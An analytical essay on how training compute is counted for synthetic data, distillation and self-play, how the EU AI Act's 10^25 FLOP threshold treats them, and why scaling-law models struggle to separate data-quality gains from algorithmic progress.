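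In self-play, a model generates its own training data by playing against itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure found better ones by exploring how the game might continue. The network then trained on the improved moves, which made the next round of search better.

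### Compute outside the student's total

Using synthetic data takes compute to train the model that generates it, to run that model, and to train the new model on the result. The usual formula, C ≈ 6ND, covers only the new model's training.

Studies of distillation often add the cost of running the teacher. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which trains small models to work out what a name in a text refers to, uses

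C = 6N_sD + 2N_tD + 2N_sD_gen.

Here N_s and N_t are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, D is the number of training tokens, and D_gen is the number of tokens the student generates for its own training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) also adds the compute used to run the teacher. Neither includes the compute used to train it.

The first two terms show how large the omission can be. Running the teacher over every training token takes 2N_tD / 6N_sD, or N_t / (3N_s), times as much compute as training the student, which is 3.3 times as much if the teacher is ten times the student's size. Reusing the teacher's output lowers the compute per student. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), for example, generates each data set once with the teacher and uses it to train students of several sizes.

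Epoch AI pointed out in a February 2026 essay that compute missing from the record is counted as an efficiency gain. The student model performs well for its recorded training compute, so a study that relies on the record finds a large gain.

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, is the standard example. In an essay on compute-based regulation, Epoch AI reports that it kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Treating the two models as equally capable and counting only DistilBERT's training compute gives an efficiency gain of about 33 times. Including BERT's training compute changes the factor to 1/1.03, or about 0.97, which is a slight loss.

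In a more recent case, researchers trained one model on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. All three had 594 million parameters and were trained with the same recipe and about the same compute. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tasks and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the other two had extra training in answering questions.

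The SYNTH model trained on about 157 billion tokens, counting repeats, which took roughly 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating the corpus took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times as much, not counting calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is therefore at equal compute only if generating the corpus is left out. Counting all of the generation compute toward this one model makes its total about nine times that of the models it is compared with. Dividing the generation compute equally among the four models in the SYNTH suite lowers that to about three times.

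Extra compute might not have closed the gap, since the Wikipedia model had already been trained on its whole corpus about 17 times. But the result doesn't show that synthetic data saves compute overall.

SYNTH's ratio is unusually high because the student models are so small. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training, and Epoch AI describes even that as relatively extreme.

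In other cases, the teacher's training matters far more than the compute used to run it. In 2025, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3 percent for R1. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1.

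R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 4 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting any discarded answers. Training the student on those tokens took about 8 × 10^20. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, several thousand times as much as those two steps together. The student also depended on Qwen2.5's pre-training.

The apparent saving depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI interprets the results as equivalent to cutting pre-training compute several-fold on GPQA, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent on MATH and 33.8 percent on GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but calls the evidence patchy.

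### One student under three rules

Suppose training a teacher takes 10^25 FLOP and training its student takes 10^24. The student matches a model that would need 10^25 FLOP without a teacher. If n students share the cost of the teacher equally, the gain is

10^25 / (10^24 + 10^25/n).

| Treatment of the teacher's training | Amount charged to the student | Gain | Gain if running the teacher also counts |
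|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Charged in full | 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Shared among ten students | 10^24 FLOP | 5 | 3.3 |

The last column assumes that both models follow the Chinchilla rule. A teacher trained with ten times the student's compute then has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so running it over the student's training tokens adds √10/3, or about 1.05, times the student's training compute.

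A developer who already has access to the teacher model should leave out the compute used to train it, because that compute has been used whether or not anyone trains a student. Someone estimating how much compute it takes to reach the student's performance from scratch should count all of it.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students gives an average that changes as students are added. If ten more students appear later, the gain rises from 5 to 6.7, although nothing about the first ten has changed. It is also unclear why all of the teacher's compute should count toward the students if the teacher is itself a product with paying users.

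In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus. Distillation beat ordinary training when the teacher already existed or had several students. When a teacher had to be trained for only one student, ordinary training was the better use of compute.

They also found that the advantage of using an existing teacher disappears once the student trains for long enough, and that how long this takes depends on the student's size. With enough data or compute, distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training.

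### Cheaper copies of known capabilities

If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP and a new method has a gain of 10, repeating that run with the new method should give a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with the old method.

Distillation doesn't work this way. It can reproduce the existing 10^25 FLOP model for 10^24 FLOP, but to get the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model for 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need a 10^26 FLOP teacher, and nobody has trained one. Anson Ho, who wrote the February essay, says that the definition of effective compute "breaks down somewhat" for this reason. Multiplying the frontier's training compute by a gain from distillation gives a level of effective compute that no model has reached.

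The limit isn't absolute, since Busbridge and colleagues found some students that outperformed their teachers. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5, so a developer may be able to combine a large model's knowledge with a newer training method and get something better than either alone.

Distillation can also make growth in compute look like software progress. If a developer uses ten times as much compute to train its next teacher model, and the new student is better than the last one at the same size, a record of the students alone shows better performance from unchanged compute. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, so these gains can't continue indefinitely for students of one size.

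Ho's objection mostly doesn't apply to self-play. AlphaGo Zero had no stronger teacher to copy, yet it surpassed every earlier Go program. It learned from the results of its games and from search, which found better moves than the network would have chosen alone.

### Algorithm, corpus or hidden compute

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example for the view that synthetic data is algorithmic. It started with the rules of Go and no human games, and generated all its training examples by playing against itself, so improvements in an outside dataset can't explain its performance. A competitor with DeepMind's code and enough compute could generate equivalent games without obtaining anything else from the company.

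It is also one of the clearest examples of how much compute can go uncounted when data is synthetic. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so an account that included only the training would miss 99.8 percent of the compute. But because the program generated its own training data, the missing compute is easy to identify and add, and any gain that remains is due to the algorithm.

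Language models are harder to account for because their teachers learned from human text. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, teacher and student trained on different parts of C4, so the student benefited indirectly from text outside its own corpus. A gain could therefore still come from better data even when the student's corpus is held fixed.

SYNTH also depends on human text. Its models did much worse than a leading model of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge, which the paper attributes to the limited set of source articles. A better set would presumably help, and that improvement would be an ordinary data gain.

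But the design of the generating procedure matters too. According to *It's All Training*, earlier synthetic corpora suffered because they relied on a single template, rewriting material as textbooks. SYNTH varies the type, difficulty, style and language of its questions, and in a fifth of cases the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the answers but kept the number of training tokens the same, accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 24.3 to 22.0 percent, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

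Synthetic data looks most like compute when a developer wants more of it, because running the model more produces more data. Generating another billion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP and requires no annotators or new web pages. However, using more compute per token doesn't reliably improve the data. *It's All Training* cites a study that found diminishing returns from rewriting text with models larger than about 3 billion parameters.

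Splitting the gain from synthetic data or distillation among compute, data and algorithms is probably most defensible, because otherwise a student model's designers get credit for work done by the teacher's designers. The compute for running the generator, and some share of the compute for training it, would count as compute. Better source material would count as data, and a better generating procedure as algorithms.

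Outsiders can rarely make this split because developers publish little about how they use compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including only about $500 million for the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion combines synthetic data generation with experiments and other research.

### What official rules count

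Some laws depend on training compute, so regulators have had to decide what counts toward it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward that total.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible should include the compute used to generate it in the total training compute. This covers discarded output, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 should count the compute for all 100.

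The guidelines say that developers need not count:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- the training of teachers used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models;
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data, if the developer discards the results.

Under these rules, the student's compute in the worked example would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that running the teacher counts. That is a fifth of the threshold, although the student performs as well as a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still classify such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

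The exemption for public data also means that two identical training runs can have different totals. A developer who made a corpus like SYNTH and kept it private would have to include the 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP used to make it, but one who downloaded the same corpus would not. The exemption is reasonable for a regulator, who can't expect developers to trace the origin of every public document, but it doesn't determine whether the data is an algorithm or an input.

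Erben and colleagues, outside experts writing for the Commission's research service, recommended a different boundary. They would count computation that directly updates the model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's self-play counts under this test because its games were most useful to the network playing them. Erben and colleagues would also count running a teacher model to produce probabilities for a student model, but not training the teacher.

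They would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whether public or private, partly for practical reasons. Developers discard very different shares of what they generate, so there is no standard amount of compute per example, and one well-known data set drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. They also argue that a company's compute total shouldn't be higher because it generated data itself instead of acquiring it elsewhere. They describe the benefit of such data as a form of algorithmic efficiency, like other improvements in data quality.

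Efficiency researchers often rely on Epoch AI's records instead. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, applies C ≈ 6ND when the details are available and counts repeated passes through the data. The total includes the pre-training of any existing model the developer builds on. According to Epoch AI's essay on regulation, it excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

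For the student model that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5, this method counts the compute used to pre-train Qwen2.5 but not the compute used to train R1, because the student started from Qwen2.5's weights and learned only from R1's answers. In an efficiency trend based on these records, the student's gains from R1 appear as software progress.

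## Why a data term is hard to add to effective-compute models

The equations that turn loss into effective compute could include a term for data quality, to separate data from algorithms. But the record of past models doesn't determine how large that term should be, and a single number may not be able to represent quality at all.

### The scaling law and its time trend

Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published with the Chinchilla rule:

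L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training many models. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

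One of Hoffmann and colleagues' fits has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Under this fit, a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536, or 2.58. Doubling the tokens divides the last term by 2^0.28, or about 1.21.

To fit models from different years with one formula, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially:

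N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so better software raises effective compute at the rate g_C = g_N + g_D. The main fit leaves out E, which is hard to estimate from the records, but including it barely changes the result.

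The central estimates imply that g_N is about 0.06 and g_D about 0.90, so effective parameters grow by 6 percent a year and effective data by a factor of about 2.5. Together, these gains halve the required compute every 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4.

Taken at face value, almost all the progress is in the data term, which could reflect better corpora or better learning algorithms.

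### One product, two causes

The ambiguity comes from the algebra, so a larger sample of the same kind would not remove it. Suppose effective data is

D_eff = D × q(t) × u(t),

where q(t) is the quality of the corpora in use at time t and u(t) is how well the training recipes of that time use each token. Both equal 1 at the reference date. The data term in the loss is then

B / (D × q(t) × u(t))^β.

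Multiplying q by any positive function k(t) that equals 1 at the reference date, and dividing u by the same function, leaves their product unchanged. The predicted loss of every model at every date therefore stays the same. Ho and colleagues' result gives only the sum of the growth rates of q and u, which is about 0.90.

The table shows two such histories for a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, using the constants above. In the first, recipes get twice as much from each token every year, while corpus quality stays constant. In the second, corpus quality doubles every year and the recipes do not change.

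| Year | Better recipes: q, u | Better corpora: q, u | Effective data | Predicted loss in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 20 billion | 2.580 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 80 billion | 2.408 |
| 4 | 1, 16 | 16, 1 | 320 billion | 2.291 |

The losses would be the same if q and u each grew by 41 percent a year, or if corpora got worse, with q halving every year while u quadrupled.

The two histories give different losses only when something changes. If the supply of better corpora ran out after year 4, the loss in year 6 would be 2.211 in the first history and 2.291 in the second.

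To separate q from u, a researcher needs either models in which the two vary separately, such as a model trained with an old recipe on a new corpus, or a measure of q that doesn't come from the loss. Some published models could provide this separate variation, since developers in the same year use different corpora. But Ho and colleagues cannot use it, because their equations assign the same q and u to every developer in a given year.

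Ignoring differences between laboratories may also distort the estimated total rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the bias could run in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. For example, if laboratories with better software also tend to train larger models, a fit can attribute the software's effect to compute.

### Everything improved at once

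Even the coarser split between parameters and data is unreliable. Ho and colleagues estimated a time trend for each term, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, although the combined effect was clearly positive. When they refitted the model to resampled versions of their records, a higher estimate for one trend tended to come with a lower estimate for the other.

The split between effective parameters and effective data can change a lot across variants of their fit. When they add a separate term for the transformer, the central estimates have effective parameters shrinking by 36 percent a year while effective data grows almost sevenfold. In a version that counts repeated passes through the data, effective parameters shrink by 40 percent a year and effective data grows more than twentyfold. Developers are unlikely to have spent a decade making parameters less useful. It is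 more likely that an error in one term is offsetting an error in the other. Both variants favor data, but Epoch AI has reported fits that favored parameters, so even the direction of the split is uncertain.

The earlier vision study had the same weakness. Erdil and Besiroglu had to specify in advance which parameter values were plausible. Without this step, about 5 percent of their resampled data sets produced unrealistic values for the effect of data.

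A data term is hard to add partly because developers increased model size (N) and dataset size (D) together, so the two terms of the scaling law shrank together. Another reason is that both grew over time. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses, so there are relatively few small recent models and hardly any large old ones. The paper argues that some of what earlier studies attributed to the passage of time may come from growth in compute.

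*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, and nobody improves the transformer in between. A study that attributes the change to time will report a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, or nearly 40 percent a year. The same error would occur with a corpus whose advantage grows with scale.

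A reader of the essay replied that, after 2018, many models of different sizes came out in the same year, which should in principle let researchers separate the effect of time from that of compute. The reader conceded that the correlation between time and compute still makes the results very noisy.

Data quality adds a third trend. To train on more text, developers had to move from small curated collections to web crawls, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that ever larger data sets may require lower-quality text. Suppose quality falls with quantity as q = D^(−s). Effective data is then D^(1−s), and a fit that ignores quality will give an exponent of β × (1 − s) instead of β. With s = 0.25, a true β of 0.28 would be estimated as 0.21. The study would underestimate the value of an additional token of constant quality, and the estimated time trend would include the difference.

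### Tokens are already part of compute

Data is hard to add as a separate input alongside compute because training compute already depends on the number of training tokens, through C ≈ 6ND. Economists don't have this problem when they treat labor and capital as separate inputs, since capital doesn't contain labor.

In the running example, 10 percent more tokens lower the loss by 0.014 and raise compute by 10 percent. A model that lists compute and tokens as separate inputs, each with a positive effect, will count this improvement twice, once as compute and once as data.

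The overlap is clearer with compute held fixed. Substituting N = C/(6D) into the scaling law gives

L = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^β.

With compute fixed, training on more tokens means using a smaller model. In the example, using 10 percent more tokens and a correspondingly smaller model lowers the loss by only about 0.002. If a developer has balanced model size and data exactly, slightly increasing the number of tokens doesn't change the loss, because the benefit of more data cancels the harm from a smaller model. So once compute is accounted for, the number of tokens explains little of the remaining variation in loss, unless a shortage of text keeps the developer from the best balance.

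Quality is different, because a better token takes no more training compute than a worse one. If a corpus is q times as good as the reference corpus, a model with N parameters trained on D of its tokens has the same loss as one of the same size trained on q × D reference tokens. The second run would take 6 × N × qD FLOP, q times as much compute as the first. Doubling data quality therefore gives a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 2 at any scale, if the scaling law holds and developers rebalance N and D.

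This is convenient, but it makes q behave exactly like an algorithmic multiplier. A modeler has to remove it from measured software progress before adding it elsewhere, and can't tell from past losses how much to remove.

A separate data input can still be useful if it measures something that compute leaves out, such as the stock of distinct text available. Training twice on the same trillion tokens doubles the compute without adding to that stock. Ho and colleagues tested three definitions of D: the size of the data set, the number of tokens seen during training including repeats, and that number with later repeats given less weight. The median time for effective compute to double was 8.4 months with the first definition, 3.5 with the second and 5.7 with the third. The last two figures exclude about 90 models with no recorded number of passes. When the researchers assumed a single pass for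 those models, both medians rose to about nine months. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these differences are weak evidence about which definition is right. But they show that even the quantity of data depends on the definition chosen and on information that many papers leave out.

### Better data by which measure?

So far, q has been a property of a corpus. In practice it is a property of a corpus and a yardstick together.

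The original scaling law measures loss on text like the training text, so changing the corpus also changes the test. Near-identical product listings are easier to predict than novels, so a model trained and tested on the listings will have a lower loss, mainly because E is lower. Studies that compare corpora by loss therefore need a fixed test text.

Testing models on a fixed text can miss gains from better training data, and two of the sources disagree about how serious this problem is. In replies to readers, Byrnes argues that the measure Ho and colleagues used is "only slightly helped by training data improvements", so their estimate is essentially about something other than data. Ho and colleagues write that their measured savings reflect both better algorithms and better data.

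The choice of training corpus can greatly affect loss on a fixed text. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3 had a perplexity of 8.27 on WikiText, a test made of Wikipedia articles. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in the training set, while keeping its size fixed, cut perplexity to 5.59. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so the loss fell from 2.11 to 1.72. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent. At that rate, algorithmic progress would take almost four years to produce the same reduction.

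Byrnes's claim is therefore too strong as a general one. But the example also supports his underlying point, because the data probably helped by resembling the test, and a corpus of worked mathematics problems would not resemble it. "Data quality" in Ho and colleagues' total means closeness to encyclopedia and newspaper prose, and there's no reason for this closeness to have risen steadily. Many of their earliest models trained only on the training portion of the benchmark, which is about as close to the test as a corpus can get. Later models trained on general web text, at first often without Wikipedia. By this measure, q may have fallen in the late 2010s and recovered afterward, although it rose by most other measures.

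In Byrnes's example, nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently, and 8 from better data. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu.

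Data plausibly plays a large role here because FineWeb-Edu's filter selects for the kind of knowledge these tasks test. But Byrnes offers the breakdown only as a rough consistency check, and the total constrains only the product of the factors. Swapping the 5 and the 8, or replacing them with 20 and 2, would fit equally well. If he is right about perplexity, measuring it on a fixed text would also give a data factor much closer to 1 for the same two corpora.

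Different benchmarks can also rank the same datasets differently. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, an older and far smaller collection, on ten mostly multiple-choice tests in English. The Pile contains computer code, patents, medical papers and parliamentary proceedings, which probably help little with such questions. They expect that coding or problem-solving benchmarks would have produced very different results.

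*LLMs on the Line* (2025) suggests that no standard formula can convert a measure of quality based on loss into benchmark performance. The paper fits curves that relate a model's training or validation loss to its loss on other tasks. The curves are shifted power laws, and their position depends more on the pretraining data than on any other design choice. Two models with the same validation loss can therefore have different losses on other tasks because they were trained on different text.

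This makes data harder to handle than recipes. If a better optimizer lowers the loss on the same corpus, the model should move along a known curve, and the improvement carries over to other tasks fairly predictably. A new corpus instead moves the model to a different curve. An effective-compute model would need a separate q for each performance measure, and a forecaster would have to choose the one relevant to the question.

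### A multiplier or a steeper curve?

Writing effective data as D × q also assumes that a better corpus multiplies effective data by the same factor at every scale. That holds if quality changes only the coefficient B, but not if it changes the exponent β.

Suppose a standard corpus has β = 0.28, a better one has β = 0.35, and the two are equally good at a billion tokens. The better corpus is then worth

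q = (D/10^9)^(0.35/0.28 − 1) = (D/10^9)^0.25

standard tokens for each of its own. At a billion tokens, q is 1. It rises to 3.2 at 100 billion tokens and 10 at 10 trillion. A small experiment would find no benefit from a corpus that saves a large training run most of its data.

Recent theory is divided on whether this happens. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the data exponent, β, from two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched the results of models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on WikiText. If it holds generally, a corpus with different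 statistics can have a different β.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes, by contrast, that the scaling exponents are fixed by general features of language models, such as the function that turns their outputs into probabilities. Details of the data would change only the coefficients. If so, a multiplier would be the right form for a data term.

The experimental evidence doesn't settle the question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found an exponent of 0.093 for loss as a function of compute. A study that used the same tokenizer and slightly different data found 0.092 to 0.106, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and dataset. The gap between 0.154 and the other results could come from the data, the tokenizer or something else. The paper also cites work by Sorscher and colleagues in which removing the right examples made the error fall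 exponentially with the amount of data, which is faster than any power law.

Both theories may be nearly right for the cases that matter here. Children's stories and encyclopedia articles differ far more than two versions of the same web crawl. A filter that removes spam might barely change the relevant statistics, in which case a multiplier would be a good approximation. A corpus with much more code or many more long documents seems more likely to change the exponent.

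Historical records are not enough to settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues tried three versions of their model that treated the exponents differently, including by letting them change over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as the main version.

Even if the multiplier is the right form, its size depends heavily on β. Suppose a new corpus reduces the data term of the loss by 10 percent. The equivalent increase in data is (1/0.9)^(1/β), which is a factor of 1.46 if β = 0.28 and a factor of 14 if β = 0.040, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. They suspect that their exponents are lower than those of Hoffmann and colleagues because most of their models fall in a range where the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart. Converting a measured improvement in loss into a value for q therefore requires choosing a β first.

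### Adding noise to measure quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, avoid the historical record and control quality directly. They add it to the scaling law as a number Q:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ).

Q measures data quality and has a maximum of 1, for fully clean and representative data, while γ determines how strongly quality affects the loss. In the simplest definition, Q is 1 minus the share of corrupted data.

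For the main experiment, they took text from C4 and damaged some of the samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones from the vocabulary. They prepared data sets of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens with between 0 and 50 percent of the samples damaged, which they recorded as values of Q from 1 to 0.5. They trained on each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs. They did the same for English-to-German translation, but blanked out half the tokens in the damaged sentence pairs instead of replacing them with random ones.

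Loss rose smoothly as data quality fell. Damaging half the samples raised the loss from 4.40 to 4.70 at 100 million tokens and from 3.58 to 3.67 at 10 billion tokens.

The data term in the fitted law equals B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so the effective-data multiplier from the earlier sections is q = Q^(γ/β).

| Test | β | γ | γ/β | Value of a token when half the samples are damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
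| Language modeling, held-out C4 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Same models, other unseen text | 0.391 | 0.337 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

In Subramanyam and colleagues' derivation, γ includes a factor of β, so effective data falls less than proportionally with quality only if γ/β is below 1. They conclude that it does because γ itself is well below 1, but for language modeling γ/β is close to 1, and the value of the data falls almost exactly in proportion to Q. Only half the tokens in a damaged sample are random, so a corpus with Q = 0.5 still has three-quarters of its tokens intact. It has lost about half its value with only a quarter of its tokens wrong, which doesn't look especially robust.

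The experiment shows that the split between q and u can be determined when someone controls quality independently. But even this simple setting runs into several of the obstacles above. The first two rows of the table come from the same models, yet the estimated value of a damaged corpus changes with the test text. The training recipe also affects γ, which in a separate check was about 0.39 at sensible learning rates, 0.18 at one that was too high and 0.04 at one that was too low. So quality and the recipe's use of data are not fully separate factors, at least when the recipe is badly tuned.

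Data quality also seems to affect more than the data term. At 10 billion tokens, the fitted law predicts that damaging half the samples raises the loss by about 0.05, but the measured increase was nearly 0.09. One possible explanation is that a model trained on partly random text learns to assign some probability to random tokens, which keeps its loss on clean text higher however much data it sees. Noise would then raise E, which a multiplier on D cannot represent.

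Each task used only one model size, so the experiments could not estimate A or α. The law may correctly describe how quality trades off against model size, but these runs didn't test that.

The larger difficulty is that web corpora don't differ in the way these data sets do. Random tokens are useless, so everyone can agree that the less noisy of two corpora is better. But an advertisement and a textbook page are both made of real sentences, and which is better depends on the test. The researchers checked that their damaged samples drift from the originals in meaning, which confirms that noise destroys information but doesn't show that FineWeb-Edu differs from FineWeb by having less of this kind of noise.

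The scale also can't represent corpora better than C4, which are the ones of most interest. C4 is assumed to have a quality Q of 1, and Q can't exceed 1 because that would require a negative corruption rate, which is meaningless.

For real corpora, Subramanyam and colleagues propose a broader definition, Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is a deficiency score that can combine noise, narrow coverage, repetition and synthetic text. They recommend that practitioners choose a small trusted collection as the reference, pick measurable signs of deficiency, and weight them by judgment or preliminary experiments. The last step before fitting is to check that Q correlates with the performance of trained models or with a measure of lost meaning.

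Such a score would help a team choose between corpora, but it is less useful for explaining past progress. If an analyst adjusts the weights until Q matches how well models performed, Q will also include the effects of whatever else improved at the same time, including training recipes. The schooling correction in growth accounting avoided this problem because its weights were wages, which did not come from the productivity figures.

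Some proposals measure the text itself. Subramanyam and colleagues discuss two such scaling laws. A 2024 law by Chang and colleagues uses how far a text can be compressed and how synthetic it looks, and a 2025 law by Chen and colleagues uses how densely the documents cluster together. An analyst could calculate measures like these for an old corpus without training a model on it, if the corpus still exists. But these measures describe variety and redundancy more than usefulness. For example, shuffling the words of a textbook makes it harder to compress, but few people would consider the shuffled text more useful.

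## Dividing a joint gain between data and algorithms

Researchers can't use published models alone to separate the effects of data and training recipes, because developers usually changed both at once. But they can train the missing combinations, an old recipe on a new corpus and a new recipe on an old one. The results show how much the new corpus helps with each recipe and how much the new recipe helps on each corpus. They don't always assign a single share of the gain to data and another to the recipe, because a new recipe may help more on one corpus than on another.

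### Training the missing combinations

Computer scientists have also used this method on SAT solvers, which are programs that search for variable values that make a logical formula true. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" in which researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both pairings solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software seem to have helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

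In the invented language model example from the start, a new recipe and a filtered corpus together gave a gain of 4, while the new recipe on the old corpus gave a gain of 2. Suppose the missing run, with the old recipe on the filtered corpus, gives a gain of 3. The table gives the compute needed to reach the same score.

| | Old corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 10 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
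| New recipe | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP |

If the developer changes the recipe first, the recipe gets credit for a factor of 2 and the corpus for another 2. If the developer changes the corpus first, the corpus gets credit for a factor of 3 and the recipe for only 1.33. More measurements would not settle the split, since the table already contains every possible run. The two changes interact, so the gain from one depends on whether the other is already in place. Without interaction, the filtered corpus would have produced a gain of 2 under either recipe, and the order would not matter.

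### Six years of recipes and corpora

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran this kind of experiment for 2019 to 2025. They represented each year with a published recipe and a public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from Ai2, and differ in architecture, optimizer, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and other settings. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is Ultra-FineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a far larger crawl.

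Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and corpora with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Because the corpora differed, they compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They accept that such scores are noisier than loss.

At 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12.0-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year. They divide 12.0 by 3.7 to report 3.24 times more gain from data. Since efficiency gains compound, counting doublings is probably fairer. Data supplied about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9, so data contributed roughly twice as much.

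A factor of 12 is far above the factor of three or less that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws from earlier comparisons of web corpora. The paper's current revision cites Patel and Han's experiment as a sign that newer corpora such as Ultra-FineWeb could matter more. The choice of benchmarks may also explain part of the difference, because a filter that favors educational pages helps most on tests of school knowledge.

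Little or none of the 12.0 comes from the larger size of newer corpora. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^19 FLOP run trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has enough tokens for this without repeating any.

### Additive scores and overlapping savings

Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. Their evidence is an additive model of the scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP,

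score = baseline + recipe effect + corpus effect,

which explains 88 percent of the variance.

If the savings in compute were independent too, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han put the joint rate at 1.57-fold a year. Their separate yearly rates are the sixth roots of 12.0 and 3.7. If they calculated the joint rate in the same way, the joint gain is 1.57^6, or about 15, which is about a third of what independent savings would give.

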